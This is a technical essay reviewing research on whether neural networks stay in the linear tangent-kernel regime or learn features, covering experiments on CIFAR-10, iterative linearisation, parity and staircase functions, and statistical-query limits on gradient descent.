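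The same would happen if the network had a more complicated circuit in place of w·x. We can write down a path kernel after training for any function gradient descent finds, so the formula doesn't exclude any function that training could otherwise reach. A chess engine is also linear in features if we choose the engine itself as the feature. Training is limited to a restricted class of functions only if the kernel stays close to its initial value, which happens only in the lazy regime.

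## Whether networks of practical size stay in that regime

The theorems guarantee a nearly constant tangent kernel only for particular widths, scalings and learning rates, and engineers may use others. Researchers have therefore tested ordinary networks. Some compared the trained network's accuracy with that of the fixed-feature model, and others measured how the kernel changes during training. Measuring the kernel is the more direct test, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

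### Accuracy with fixed features

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and applies the same weights at every position. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient way to compute the exact tangent kernel of such a network at infinite width. They compared these kernels with trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer and were trained without data augmentation, weight decay and other refinements that the kernels lacked. A "pooled" network averages each channel over the whole image before its last layer, and a "plain" one doesn't. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

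| Layers | Plain network | Plain kernel | Pooled network | Pooled kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

With four or more layers, the pooled kernels are 5 to 7 points less accurate than the corresponding networks. Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits and that theory confined to the lazy regime probably can't fully explain why networks work. The plain models are more interesting for learned algorithms, because depth lets later operations act on the results of earlier ones. Going from 4 layers to 21 raises the plain network's accuracy by 15 points and lowers the kernel's by 1, so only the model that could change its features gained from depth. This may not be general, since the pooled networks gain little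 from depth after the first few layers.

A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that whether a network or its infinite-width kernel is more accurate depends on the architecture. A fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units got 48% on CIFAR-10, while its kernel got 58%. Averaging the predictions of 64 such networks, each with a different random start, closed the gap, so the single network did worse mainly because of the random term left over from initialisation (the bracketed term in the prediction formula given earlier). An eight-layer convolutional network with pooling did better than its kernel, 80% to 77%, and averaging 64 networks widened the lead.

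Rescaling the images to reduce the correlations between pixels helped the kernels a great deal, raising the pooled kernel's accuracy to 83%. Lee and colleagues also cite a kernel from other researchers that reached almost 90%, although it corresponds to no finite network and its designers tuned it partly on the test images. A model with carefully chosen fixed features can therefore do well on CIFAR-10, so a small gap in accuracy between a kernel and a network is poor evidence that the network's features stayed fixed.

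Their experiments also show that two common training practices break the match between networks and kernels, even at large widths. One is using a learning rate above the threshold in the 2019 theorem on linearised networks. The other is weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a lazy network's weights stay near their random starting values. Weight decay improved accuracy by 1 to 2 points in every architecture. Combined with early stopping, it improved the plain convolutional network by 10 to 15 points, making it more accurate than its kernel.

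The same study tested whether networks benefit from reusing an operation. A plain convolutional network applies one filter everywhere, so a shifted image produces shifted activations. At infinite width, this property provably has no effect on the output. When the researchers shifted the test images, a plain network with 512 channels lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network, which has no shared filters. A network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. The researchers conjecture that networks can benefit from this property only far from the kernel regime. If so, a network trained in the lazy regime can fail to benefit from a reusable operation built into its architecture.

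In an even more restricted infinite model, only the last layer learns. Hebbar used this model for his argument about ensembles of features, and it usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel in these experiments. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, studies its Bayesian form. He points out that the kernel depends only on design choices such as depth and activation function, so the model can't learn any representation from data, and that its accuracy is considerably lower than that of the best networks trained with SGD.

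A linearised network of ordinary width can do worse than the infinite kernel because it hasn't finished fitting its data, rather than because of anything to do with feature learning. Lee and colleagues trained a linearised pooled network for more than 10 million steps, and it still classified less than 90% of the training images and about 70% of the test images correctly. Pooling slows training by making the gap between the fastest- and slowest-shrinking components of the error about a thousand times larger. The network's poor score therefore doesn't measure what its features could express.

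### How far the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel itself. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, which they trained on CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version with the usual recipe. At various times they computed the table of kernel values between training examples and compared two such tables by

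distance = 1 − Tr(KK′ᵀ)/(‖K‖‖K′‖),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The distance is zero if one table is a multiple of the other. For the two-layer toy network f(x) = a(w·x) from the discussion of path kernels, the table for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) has diagonal entries 1 and 1 before training and 3 and 2 afterwards, with zeros elsewhere. The distance is 1 − 5/√26, or about 0.02. That is a tiny number for a network that has learned the only feature its task needs, so a small kernel distance doesn't prove that the change was unimportant.

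Fort and colleagues therefore also tested whether the changes were useful. They trained the full network for a while, froze the kernel, and continued with linearised training from that point. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then kept changing at a steady rate. Within three or four epochs, it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. A kernel frozen between 15% and 45% of the way through training did as well as the full network. They found similar results for a wider ResNet and a simple convolutional network.

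These networks start outside the lazy regime and then move closer to it. For more than half of training, a linear model over the features available by then would have worked just as well. dsj argued that the weights of large networks move too little at any point in training for multiplicative effects to matter. In these experiments, that claim is wrong at the beginning but may be roughly right later.

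But the start of training, which linear theory describes worst, determines the region of low loss where the network ends up. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the copies separately on different random batches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended up in the same region, and the loss rose little along the straight line between their weights. Copies made earlier ended up in different regions.

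### Models made of many linear steps

Some studies apply the mathematics of linear models to only part of training, or apply it repeatedly. These studies are easy to mistake for evidence that the features stay fixed.

*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* studies the start of training. In one experiment, a two-layer network learns from 20,000 examples with 50 inputs each. For the first 1,000 steps, its losses were indistinguishable from those of a simple model that is nearly linear in the raw inputs. Then the simple model stopped improving while the network continued to improve. The theorem that explains the early agreement requires only a modest width, which is somewhat more units than inputs when the first layer trains alone. It also allows the network to leave the kernel regime later. For well-conditioned data, the agreement lasts until the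 simple model has found its best fit, so the network learns anything beyond that fit only afterwards.

A model that is linear in its weights can fit more functions if its features are updated during training. Take a network sin(cx) with a single weight c, which starts at 1 and must be trained to fit sin(2x) for inputs between 0 and π. Linearised at c = 1, the network is sin(x) + (c − 1)·x·cos(x). The best choice of c in this linear model removes only 44% of the initial squared error, because x·cos(x) is the wrong feature. Suppose we instead increase c in steps of 0.1 and linearise again after each step. The feature becomes x·cos(1.1x), then x·cos(1.2x), and the error is gone when c reaches 2, although every step used a linear model.

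*Understanding Sparse Feature Updates in Deep Networks using Iterative Linearisation* (Goldwaser and Ge, 2022) turns this idea into a training method. The method linearises the network, trains the linear model for K steps, puts the resulting weights back into the real network, and linearises again. With K = 1 this is ordinary gradient descent, and with K = ∞ the features never change. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 82.3% accuracy with K = 1 and 81.4% with K = 5 million. Across their experiments, 8 to 12 feature updates came close to the accuracy that ordinary training reached with hundreds of thousands of updates.

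Never updating the features (K = ∞) was much worse. Goldwaser and Ge followed an approach of Vyas and colleagues (2022) and trained on subsets of the data of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data at the same rate for every finite K they tried, but more slowly for K = ∞. A comparison at one dataset size would not have shown that the disadvantage of fixed features grew with more data.

Accuracy depends on more than the number of updates. In another experiment, Goldwaser and Ge solved each linear problem completely before linearising again, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 69.4% for ordinary training. They suggest that the network fitted its training data before it could learn good features. In the earlier experiment, training with K = 5 million reached a final accuracy close to that of ordinary training, but the features it learned were less useful to a linear classifier. Goldwaser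 and Ge warn that most results come from single runs on CIFAR-10 and may not carry over to transformers.

At the far end is a description that renews the features at every step. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximate a trained network by

f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₜ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁)·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

where t numbers the training steps and T is the last one. Each term is the linear prediction for one step, using the gradient at the weights reached so far. They tested it on a network with three layers of 200 units that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. For small learning rates the error was negligible, and it was orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single linearisation at the start. AdamW, a variant of Adam, needed smaller learning rates than SGD because it takes larger steps.

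This accuracy doesn't support step 1 of the argument against learned algorithms, because the telescoping model, like the path kernel, fits any smooth network trained in small enough steps, including one that has learned a loop. Jeffares and colleagues distinguish the model from lazy training, and they cite *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) among the studies that highlight how lazy and real networks differ. The table shows what each description assumes about features.

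| Description | Source of the features | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| Network linearised at the start | Gradients at the random weights | Never |
| Simple model of early training | The raw inputs and, if the second layer trains, their length | Never, but it covers only early training |
| Kernel frozen partway | Gradients after some training | Until the freeze |
| Iterative linearisation | Gradients at the current weights | Every K steps |
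| Telescoping model | Gradients at the current weights | Every step |

### Fine-tuning and transfer

Engineers often train a network on one task (pretraining) and then continue training it on another, usually with less data (fine-tuning). Because fine-tuning starts from trained weights, the linear approximation around those weights uses the pretrained network's gradients as its features. Fine-tuning could therefore be completely lazy even if pretraining had changed the features substantially.

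The frozen-kernel experiments of Fort and colleagues partly resemble fine-tuning, because their linear stage builds on features already learned, but the task stays the same. Goldwaser and Ge suggest that rare feature updates might make fine-tuning large language models more efficient, but they haven't tested this. If fine-tuning is lazy, it only recombines features from pretraining, so any search procedure in the fine-tuned model would have to be built from those features. This wouldn't tell us whether pretraining can create a search procedure.

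Transfer was also the main subject of the forum debate in which John Wentworth raised his point about combinations of units. The post argued that a tangent-kernel model can't do transfer learning, because training on the first task only changes where the second regression starts. Wentworth first questioned whether the units really stay fixed over many training steps. He accepted the proof in the original tangent-kernel paper when the post's author cited it, but still doubted the interpretation. He replied that when several solutions fit the new data, the starting point can influence which one the model reaches, and this might be enough for transfer. He also thought that kernels captured everything important about performance on the original task. If they couldn't transfer, then transfer in real networks would need a completely different explanation from the one for ordinary good performance,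 which he found implausible. He mentioned one small study that seemed to show a kernel transferring.

The author conceded that "can't" was careless and called it the minimal amount of transfer possible. The earlier formula for kernel predictions makes this precise if the function g learned on the first task takes the place of the untrained network:

f(x) = g(x) + K(x, X)K⁻¹(y − g(X)),

where X and y are the new examples and their answers. If a test input has no similarity to any new example, the second term is zero and the prediction is still g(x). This is ideal if the new task is the same as the old. But if the correct answer is now −g(x), the error is 2g(x), twice what a model starting from zero would make. The two tasks need exactly the same features, and the earlier training made things worse. In the author's example, it isn't enough that both tasks involve eyes. The eyes have to correlate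 with the answer in the same way.

The author later read the study Wentworth had mentioned and found that it used the kernel of a network already trained with SGD, so the features came from ordinary training.

The author also reported a study that compared ordinary training with the kernels of finite networks. The kernels were 0.5 points less accurate on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Wentworth said this moved him moderately towards the view that kernel models don't learn features. When he asked whether feature learning should disappear as networks grow, the author thought not, because engineers usually increase depth along with width, and the kernel limit doesn't apply in that case.

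Another participant offered a better objection to the claim that no car detector exists at the start. Pruning experiments have shown that a large random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained one, so perhaps the detector is already there or needs only slight changes. Goldwaser and Ge explain that this doesn't help a linear model, because pruning searches a far more varied set of functions than reweighting the gradients does. A network with a million weights has a million gradient features but 2^1,000,000 subsets of weights, and deleting weights in one layer changes the inputs to the next. A detector may therefore exist as a subnetwork but not as a feature that the linear model can weight.

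### Using the kernel as a baseline

In a separate forum discussion about theories of deep learning, one participant proposed using the tangent kernel to study what feature learning contributes. A kernel often scores within a few points of the real network, so one can look at the examples it gets wrong. The participant expected these to be the ones that need interacting circuits (groups of units whose effects depend on one another), because the kernel treats each weight's contribution as independent. Another participant asked whether anyone had used tangent kernels to explain why language models can do one real task and not another. The first said no, but added that one could study mathematically which functions a transformer's kernel learns easily, and that nobody had bothered to.

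This would be a useful test for learned algorithms because it would identify specific inputs to investigate, not just a difference in average accuracy. But the measurements above indicate that a single network can fail where its kernel succeeds because of its random start, and that a linearised network can fail because it hasn't finished training. One would need to average several networks, use linear models that have fully fitted their data, and look for errors that remain. Better fixed features might remove even those errors, as the gain from rescaling the images suggests.

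### Why linear regression still predicts the curves

Linear regression reproduces some of the best-known behaviour of neural networks, such as double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. This surprised people because they had learned from textbooks that a model with too many parameters overfits.

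Fixed features are enough to produce the effect. Suppose a linear regression has n = 100 training examples, p independent random features and label noise of variance 1, and gradient descent starts from zero. The noise adds an average squared error of p/(n − p − 1) to predictions when p is below 99, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is above 101. With 50 features, this added error is about 1. With 95, it is almost 24, because the model needs very large weights to fit the noise when it has nearly as many features as examples. With 200 features it is about 1 again, and with 1,000 it is 0.11, because the fit is spread over many features and each needs only a small weight.

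This calculation doesn't involve learning features, so we can't infer from double descent whether a network learned any. Nor can we infer it from the smooth fall of a scaling curve, which plots error against the amount of data or the size of the model. A linear model and a network may both have curves that fall smoothly, with one falling faster, as they do across the dataset sizes in Goldwaser and Ge's experiment.

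Linear models dominate the theory partly because researchers can solve them. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical results, says that the most complete results on how networks with more weights than data points generalise come from the linear regime. Its section on those results explicitly leaves aside whether the linear approximation is accurate.

The forum note *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* proposes a reason why the results carry over to networks that aren't linear. It suggests that a network splits its input into many low-dimensional features, that the data vary fairly smoothly within each, and that many weight updates affect only a small cluster of similar examples. A smooth function is almost linear within such a cluster, so each of these updates amounts to a small linear regression. The note presents this as a hot take, without confidence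 that it is correct. If it is correct, a collection of linear regressions at different levels of detail should describe a network better than a single one. The proposal is also compatible with learned features, because training can produce the low-dimensional features in which the regressions take place.

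## What fixed features cannot learn cheaply, and what learned features add

Fixed and learned features can produce similar learning curves on photographs, so we can't use such curves to determine what a fixed-feature model is unable to learn. Theorists have therefore turned to artificial tasks, where they can calculate how much more data a model needs when its features are fixed in advance. According to step 2 of the argument against learned algorithms, the data needed to pick out a complicated feature grow exponentially with the feature's complexity.

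### The ensemble prior on new inputs

In Hebbar's toy model of this "ensemble prior", a fraction p of the N features match all d training labels (+1 or −1), and the rest are +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. The perfect features get most of the credit only if p exceeds about 1/d, so a 20-bit feature, with p = 2^(−20), requires about a million examples.

The calculation concerns credit for fitting the training labels, and errors on new inputs are a different matter. On a new input, each coin-flip feature is as likely to push the output up as down, whatever weight it received, so these contributions mostly cancel. The perfect features all push the same way. If they are also right on new inputs, the model's output is

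f(x) = s·y(x) + noise, with s = pd/(pd + 1 − p),

where y(x) is the correct label and s is the perfect features' share of the credit. When s is small, the noise has a typical size of √(d/N), which goes to zero as the number of features grows.

Take the 20-bit feature with only 1,000 examples instead of a million. The perfect features then get about 0.1% of the credit. With a trillion features, the output on a new input is about 0.00095 times the correct label, and the noise is thirty times smaller, so the model gets practically every sign right. Its squared error is close to 1, hardly better than always answering zero, but a classifier needs only the sign. (With a billion features, the noise is about as large as the signal, and 83% of the signs are right.)

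The pessimistic conclusion therefore also requires the imperfect features to make the same mistakes. Suppose one feature in 2^10 follows a simpler rule that gives the right label on 90% of inputs. These features are all wrong on the same 10% of inputs, so their contributions don't cancel. Solving the regression again shows that the model follows the simpler rule wherever it disagrees with the correct one, until the number of examples d exceeds about c/(p(1 − c²)), where c = 0.8 is the correlation between the two rules. Accuracy therefore stays at 90% until about 2.3 million examples.

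So when mistakes are shared, the amount of data needed is exponential again. Real random networks probably have shared mistakes, since their units tend to respond alike to similar inputs. But the exact amount of data still depends on Hebbar's guess that a feature of C bits has a share of 2^(−C).

### Counting dimensions

Another argument does not depend on guesses about which features are common. It uses parity functions, which *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) explains with a light bulb. The bulb is controlled by k of n switches, and flipping any one of these k always changes whether it is on or off. A learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and must work out which k matter. If we write on and off as +1 and −1, the bulb's state is the product of the k relevant switches. For example, x₁x₄x₇ is a parity of three bits.

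There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, one for each subset of the bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are perpendicular as vectors, and a model that has learned one is no closer to predicting another.

Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, works out what this means for a model with r fixed features. The features span a space of at most r dimensions, so we can choose r perpendicular functions u₁, …, uᵣ of length 1 that cover it. The best weighted sum of the features explains a share of a parity φ's variance equal to

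(u₁·φ)² + (u₂·φ)² + … + (uᵣ·φ)²,

where u·φ is the average of u(x)φ(x) over all inputs. Now add this up over all the parities. They are perpendicular, and together they can express every function of n bits, so the terms (u₁·φ)² add up to exactly 1, as the squared coordinates of an arrow of length 1 do. The same goes for each of the other functions, so the total is r and the average share is r/2ⁿ. For 30 bits and a million features, that is 10⁶/2³⁰, or about 0.1%.

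We can check this by hand with two bits, where the four parities are 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The feature x₁ explains all of the parity x₁ and none of the other three, for a total of 1. A feature that is nonzero on only one of the four inputs explains a quarter of each parity, which also adds up to 1.

The proof applies to any features. Each of the million features could be the output of a long program with loops, and the average would still be 0.1%, because the features are chosen before the target parity is known. The objection about signs doesn't help here either, because the model can scale up its weights, so a small multiple of the right answer already counts as the full answer. But the result is an average over all parities, and any particular parity is easy for a model that happens to have it as a feature.

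A kernel may have infinitely many features, but after training on m examples, its answer is a weighted sum of the m functions K(x, xᵢ). The same lower bound therefore applies to the number of examples. To guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every parity of n bits, a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)·2ⁿ examples, which is 966 million for 30 bits and ε = 0.1. For parities of exactly k bits, the number of ways to choose k bits out of n replaces 2ⁿ. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100, so with the same ε the kernel method needs at least about 146,000 examples.

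Far fewer examples are enough to identify the right subset. Each example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 30 random examples almost always leave only the right one of the 161,700. For parities of any size, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Hsu adds that the bound is no lower when a kernel method can choose in advance which inputs to have labelled. With the same choice, other efficient algorithms can learn any parity, even if some of the labels are wrong.

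Random features also do badly on functions that look much easier. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) proves that the number of random features needed to approximate a single ReLU unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs, however large the weights on those features are.

### Where gradient descent does better

Networks that learn features do not beat kernels on parities of many bits. A network with one hidden layer can represent the parity of k bits with k + 1 ReLU units, because the parity depends only on how many of the bits are −1, and the units can build a zigzag that goes up and down as this count rises. But Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent with added random noise, starting from the usual random weights, needs exponentially many steps in k to reach a correlation with the parity that is more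 than exponentially small.

A unit with random weights switches on for about half of all inputs, and that half contains almost equal numbers of inputs with parity +1 and −1. The gradient depends on the difference between these two numbers, which for a parity of 100 bits is typically below 0.00001 of all inputs. The noise is then much larger than the gradient, so the weights change at random. Because the constants in the proof are loose, the theorem covers only parities of about 2,200 bits or more when there are 1,000 units, 3,000 input bits, noise of variance 1 and a million steps. In practice, training already fails at moderate sizes.

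Gradient descent can learn parities of a few bits with a smaller model than a kernel needs, but not with many fewer examples. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) shows that a two-layer network can learn a parity of k out of n bits from on the order of nᵏ examples, which is about as many as a kernel needs. The network's width depends only on k, while the number of dimensions a kernel needs grows as a power of n that increases with k.

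Learned features have a much larger advantage when something in the data indicates which bits are relevant. Daniely and Malach, for example, changed the input distribution so that those bits correlate with the answer. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* covers a related parity task on which gradient descent reaches a small error, while a fixed-feature model needs either the number of features or the size of the weights to be exponential in k. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proves a lower bound by showing that its family of tasks includes sparse parity problems, so the parity bound applies to any features chosen without seeing the data.

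Damian and colleagues prove a similar result for smoother functions, polynomials of degree k that depend on only a few directions in an n-dimensional input. Kernels need on the order of nᵏ examples to learn them. Gradient descent on a two-layer network learns a representation that depends only on the relevant directions. Unlike a fixed kernel, the network can reuse what it learned for a second task that has the same directions but a different polynomial, and the number of new examples it needs doesn't depend on n.

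**Staircase functions** show how gradient descent builds such features. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three relevant bits hidden among n:

h₁ = z₁z₂z₃ and h₂ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

With n input bits, any fixed-feature model needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either h₁ or h₂, which is a billion when n is 1,000. A two-layer network trained by SGD in the mean-field scaling, where the features change during training, can learn h₂ from a number of examples proportional to n, but it can't learn h₁ from that few.

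To see why, take a unit σ(w·x) whose weights start near zero. While the network's output is still small, training pushes the weight wᵢ in proportion to the average of h(x)σ′(w·x)xᵢ. Expanding σ′ around zero gives the leading terms for h₂:

push on w₁ ≈ σ′(0)
push on w₂ ≈ σ″(0)w₁
push on w₃ ≈ σ‴(0)w₁w₂

So w₁ grows at once, w₂ starts growing once w₁ is no longer tiny, and w₃ starts once neither w₁ nor w₂ is tiny. For h₁, the push on each weight is σ‴(0) times the product of the other two. All three weights start near zero, so they barely change for a long time.

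Abbe and colleagues call the condition behind this the merged-staircase property. A function has it if some ordering of its products introduces at most one new bit at a time. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ lacks it because z₂ and z₃ enter together, and the weight on each can grow only once the other has grown. The property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to n, and it is almost sufficient. The exceptions are symmetric functions such as z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄. Swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves this function unchanged, so the weights on each pair stay equal and the network can't distinguish z₁z₃ from z₂z₃. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the problem.

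Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how far a function is from a staircase by its leap, which is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD on ordinary fully connected networks needs about n^(k−1) steps to learn a function with leap k, when k is at least 2. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and some restrictions on how SGD runs.

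In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units learned a function that depends on 14 of its 100 input bits. The function was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in stages, with long plateaus between them, as the network learned one product after another.

A target with a large leap takes far fewer steps to learn if it also includes an intermediate product. The product of six bits alone has leap 6, so by the conjecture learning it takes on the order of n⁵ steps. Adding the product of the first three bits to the target reduces the leap to 3 and the steps to the order of n². With n = 100, and ignoring constants, that is ten thousand steps instead of ten billion.

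Staircases are relevant to learned algorithms because a later product in a staircase uses an earlier one, as a later step in a program uses an earlier result. Gradient descent can therefore build one feature on another, which reweighting fixed features cannot do. But the intermediate products must appear in the target. An algorithm whose intermediate results do not affect the average answer would give gradient descent as little signal as a parity of many bits does.

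### Sums over every possible feature

There is still a way to describe learned features with a linear model, which is to put every possible feature on the list from the start. For a two-layer network, this means giving a weight a(w) to every possible hidden unit σ(w·x) and integrating over all w:

f(x) = ∫ a(w)σ(w·x) dw.

Francis Bach studied such models under the name convex neural networks. For the usual losses, the training loss is a convex function of the weights a, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Although the features never change, the model can behave either like a kernel or like a network that has learned features, depending on how training penalises large weights.

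An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Suppose a hundred identical features each equal 1, and the model should output 1. Giving one feature a weight of 1 makes either penalty 1. Giving all hundred a weight of 0.01 makes the L2 penalty 0.01 and the L1 penalty 1. An L2 penalty therefore favors spreading the weight over many features, and an L1 penalty doesn't. Kernel methods correspond to L2, as does gradient descent from zero on fixed features.

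Replacing the L2 penalty with L1 changes the ensemble prior. To fit the labels, the weighted sum of features must have an inner product of d with them. A feature that matches every label contributes d per unit of weight, and every other feature contributes less. The L1 penalty is therefore smallest when all the weight is on features that match every label, however rare they are. The simpler rule from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time, gets no weight once the data contain one of its mistakes. Thirty examples contain none of its mistakes only 4% of the time, and only about one coin-flip feature in a billion matches all 30 labels by chance. So about 30 examples are enough to learn the 20-bit feature, which needed 2.3 million under L2. Step 2's exponential need for data therefore comes from the L2 penalty, and a model that is linear in its weights can avoid it.

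However, the model now has to find the rare features. If one feature in a million is perfect, finding it means searching through about a million, and that number again grows exponentially with complexity. The difficulty has moved from data to computation. For sparse parity, *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* likewise puts the data needed at the order of k·log n examples, but reports a widespread belief that the computation grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, at least for algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. In their paper on leaps, Abbe and colleagues criticize Bach's approach and related work for showing that networks can exploit hidden low-dimensional structure if the best solution is found, but giving no efficient algorithm for finding it.

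Weight decay gives ordinary training a tendency towards L1. Consider one ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. Its contribution depends only on the product c = a‖w‖ and the direction of w, since doubling w and halving a leaves the unit's contribution unchanged. Weight decay on both layers adds a penalty of ½(a² + ‖w‖²). For a given c, the minimum of this penalty is |c|, reached when |a| = ‖w‖. An L2 penalty on the weights of a two-layer network therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the contributions of its units. This effect disappears in the lazy regime, because the units' incoming weights hardly move.

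### How networks find features

If training doesn't search through millions of candidates, it needs some cheaper guide to useful features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that the guide is the sensitivity of the network's output to each layer's inputs. For a layer with weight matrix W, they compute the average gradient outer product

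M = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the gradient is with respect to the input of that layer and m is the number of training examples. Each diagonal entry of M is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input. Their claim is that WᵀW, which describes how the layer stretches its input, becomes proportional to M during training. In other words, the layer amplifies the directions that influence the output most. For the toy network f(x) = a(w·x), this holds exactly, since the gradient is aw, M is a²wwᵀ, and WᵀW is wwᵀ.

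The evidence for deeper networks is mostly correlational. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, and the median correlation between WᵀW and M was above 0.85. They started the first layer's weights near zero so that leftover random weights wouldn't obscure the match. Their proof covers only special cases, such as networks whose only trainable layer starts at zero.

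M can also reveal features that nobody intended the network to learn. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 91% accuracy, but it relied on the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27 points.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then applied the idea to kernel machines. They train an ordinary kernel machine, compute M from its predictions, use M to reweight the inputs, and train again. This method, which they call a Recursive Feature Machine, did better than earlier methods on two collections of tabular tasks totalling more than 150 datasets. Each round is a linear fit with fixed features, as in iterative linearisation, and the method learns features between rounds.

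This procedure can amplify only what the current model already responds to, so it needs an initial signal to build on, such as the one the term z₁ provides in a staircase.

Another account describes when new features appear. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero although some directions still lead downhill, so training slows near it and the loss plateaus. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that wide networks contain saddles that correspond to narrower networks. For example, if we train a network with one hidden unit until its gradient is zero, then copy it into a network with 100 hidden units and leave the other 99 at zero, the gradient is still zero, though the larger network could do better. Also, two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a wide network can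 behave like a narrow one for a long time.

Starting from small weights, training can move from one such saddle to the next, adding one or a few effective units at each stage. Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why the units don't all grow together. In linear networks, some directions in the data correlate more strongly with the answer, and the weights grow along these first. In networks where a unit's output is quadratic in its weights, such as a simplified form of attention, units that start larger grow disproportionately faster. For example, if two units follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.01 and 0.005, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has only reached 0.0099.

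The same picture applies to several architectures. As they train, ReLU networks learn functions with more kinks, convolutional networks use more filters, and attention models use more attention heads. Each network therefore relies on a few features at first rather than a broad ensemble. But simplicity here is measured by the number of units, not by program length, so a feedforward network that runs a short loop for many turns could count as very complicated.

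Large random initial weights usually prevent stagewise growth, and the tanh activation function may prevent it even when the initial weights are small. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, although many deeper networks in the experiments behaved similarly.

### Strong feature learning and good features

The two accounts describe how features change, but a large change may not improve generalization. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) separates the strength of feature learning from its quality, which it measures as the error of the network's tangent kernel on new data minus that of the trained network. On staircase functions, networks had orders of magnitude lower error than their kernels when trained on more than about a thousand examples. On CIFAR-10, the two performed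 similarly up to about ten thousand examples.

To measure strength, they used existing measures of how far a network's internal representations move, and compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels leave nothing general to learn, so a measure of useful features should separate the two cases. The change in the tangent kernel did not separate them on CIFAR-10. It seemed to at first on staircase functions, but multiplying the network's output by 100 erased the difference while hardly changing the error on new data. A measure based on the last hidden layer also gave similar values for true and shuffled labels on both tasks.

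In ordinary networks, how far the kernel moves during training doesn't by itself show whether the features improved. A large movement rules out the lazy regime, but the features may have changed only to memorise the training data. Features can also be good when the kernel barely moves, since the initial ones may already suit the task. Fort and colleagues' frozen-kernel experiments are stronger evidence because they also included accuracy measurements.

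### Limits on gradient descent, and networks built to avoid them

Staircases and parities suggest that gradient descent finds features when simple averages reveal them. Theorists make this precise with statistical queries, which return the average, over all inputs, of some function of the input and its label. The answer may contain a small error. A gradient is an average of this kind. In 1998, Michael Kearns proved that any algorithm restricted to statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to learn some parities. The parities are perpendicular to one another, so each query gives information about only a few of them. The bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, because it works with individual examples.

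The number of almost perpendicular functions in a class also limits what fixed features can approximate. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a class contains more than polynomially many such functions, no kernel class of polynomial size can approximate every function in it, even weakly. Parities of many bits are therefore hard for kernels and gradient descent for the same reason, so a network's failure to learn them doesn't show that its features stayed fixed.

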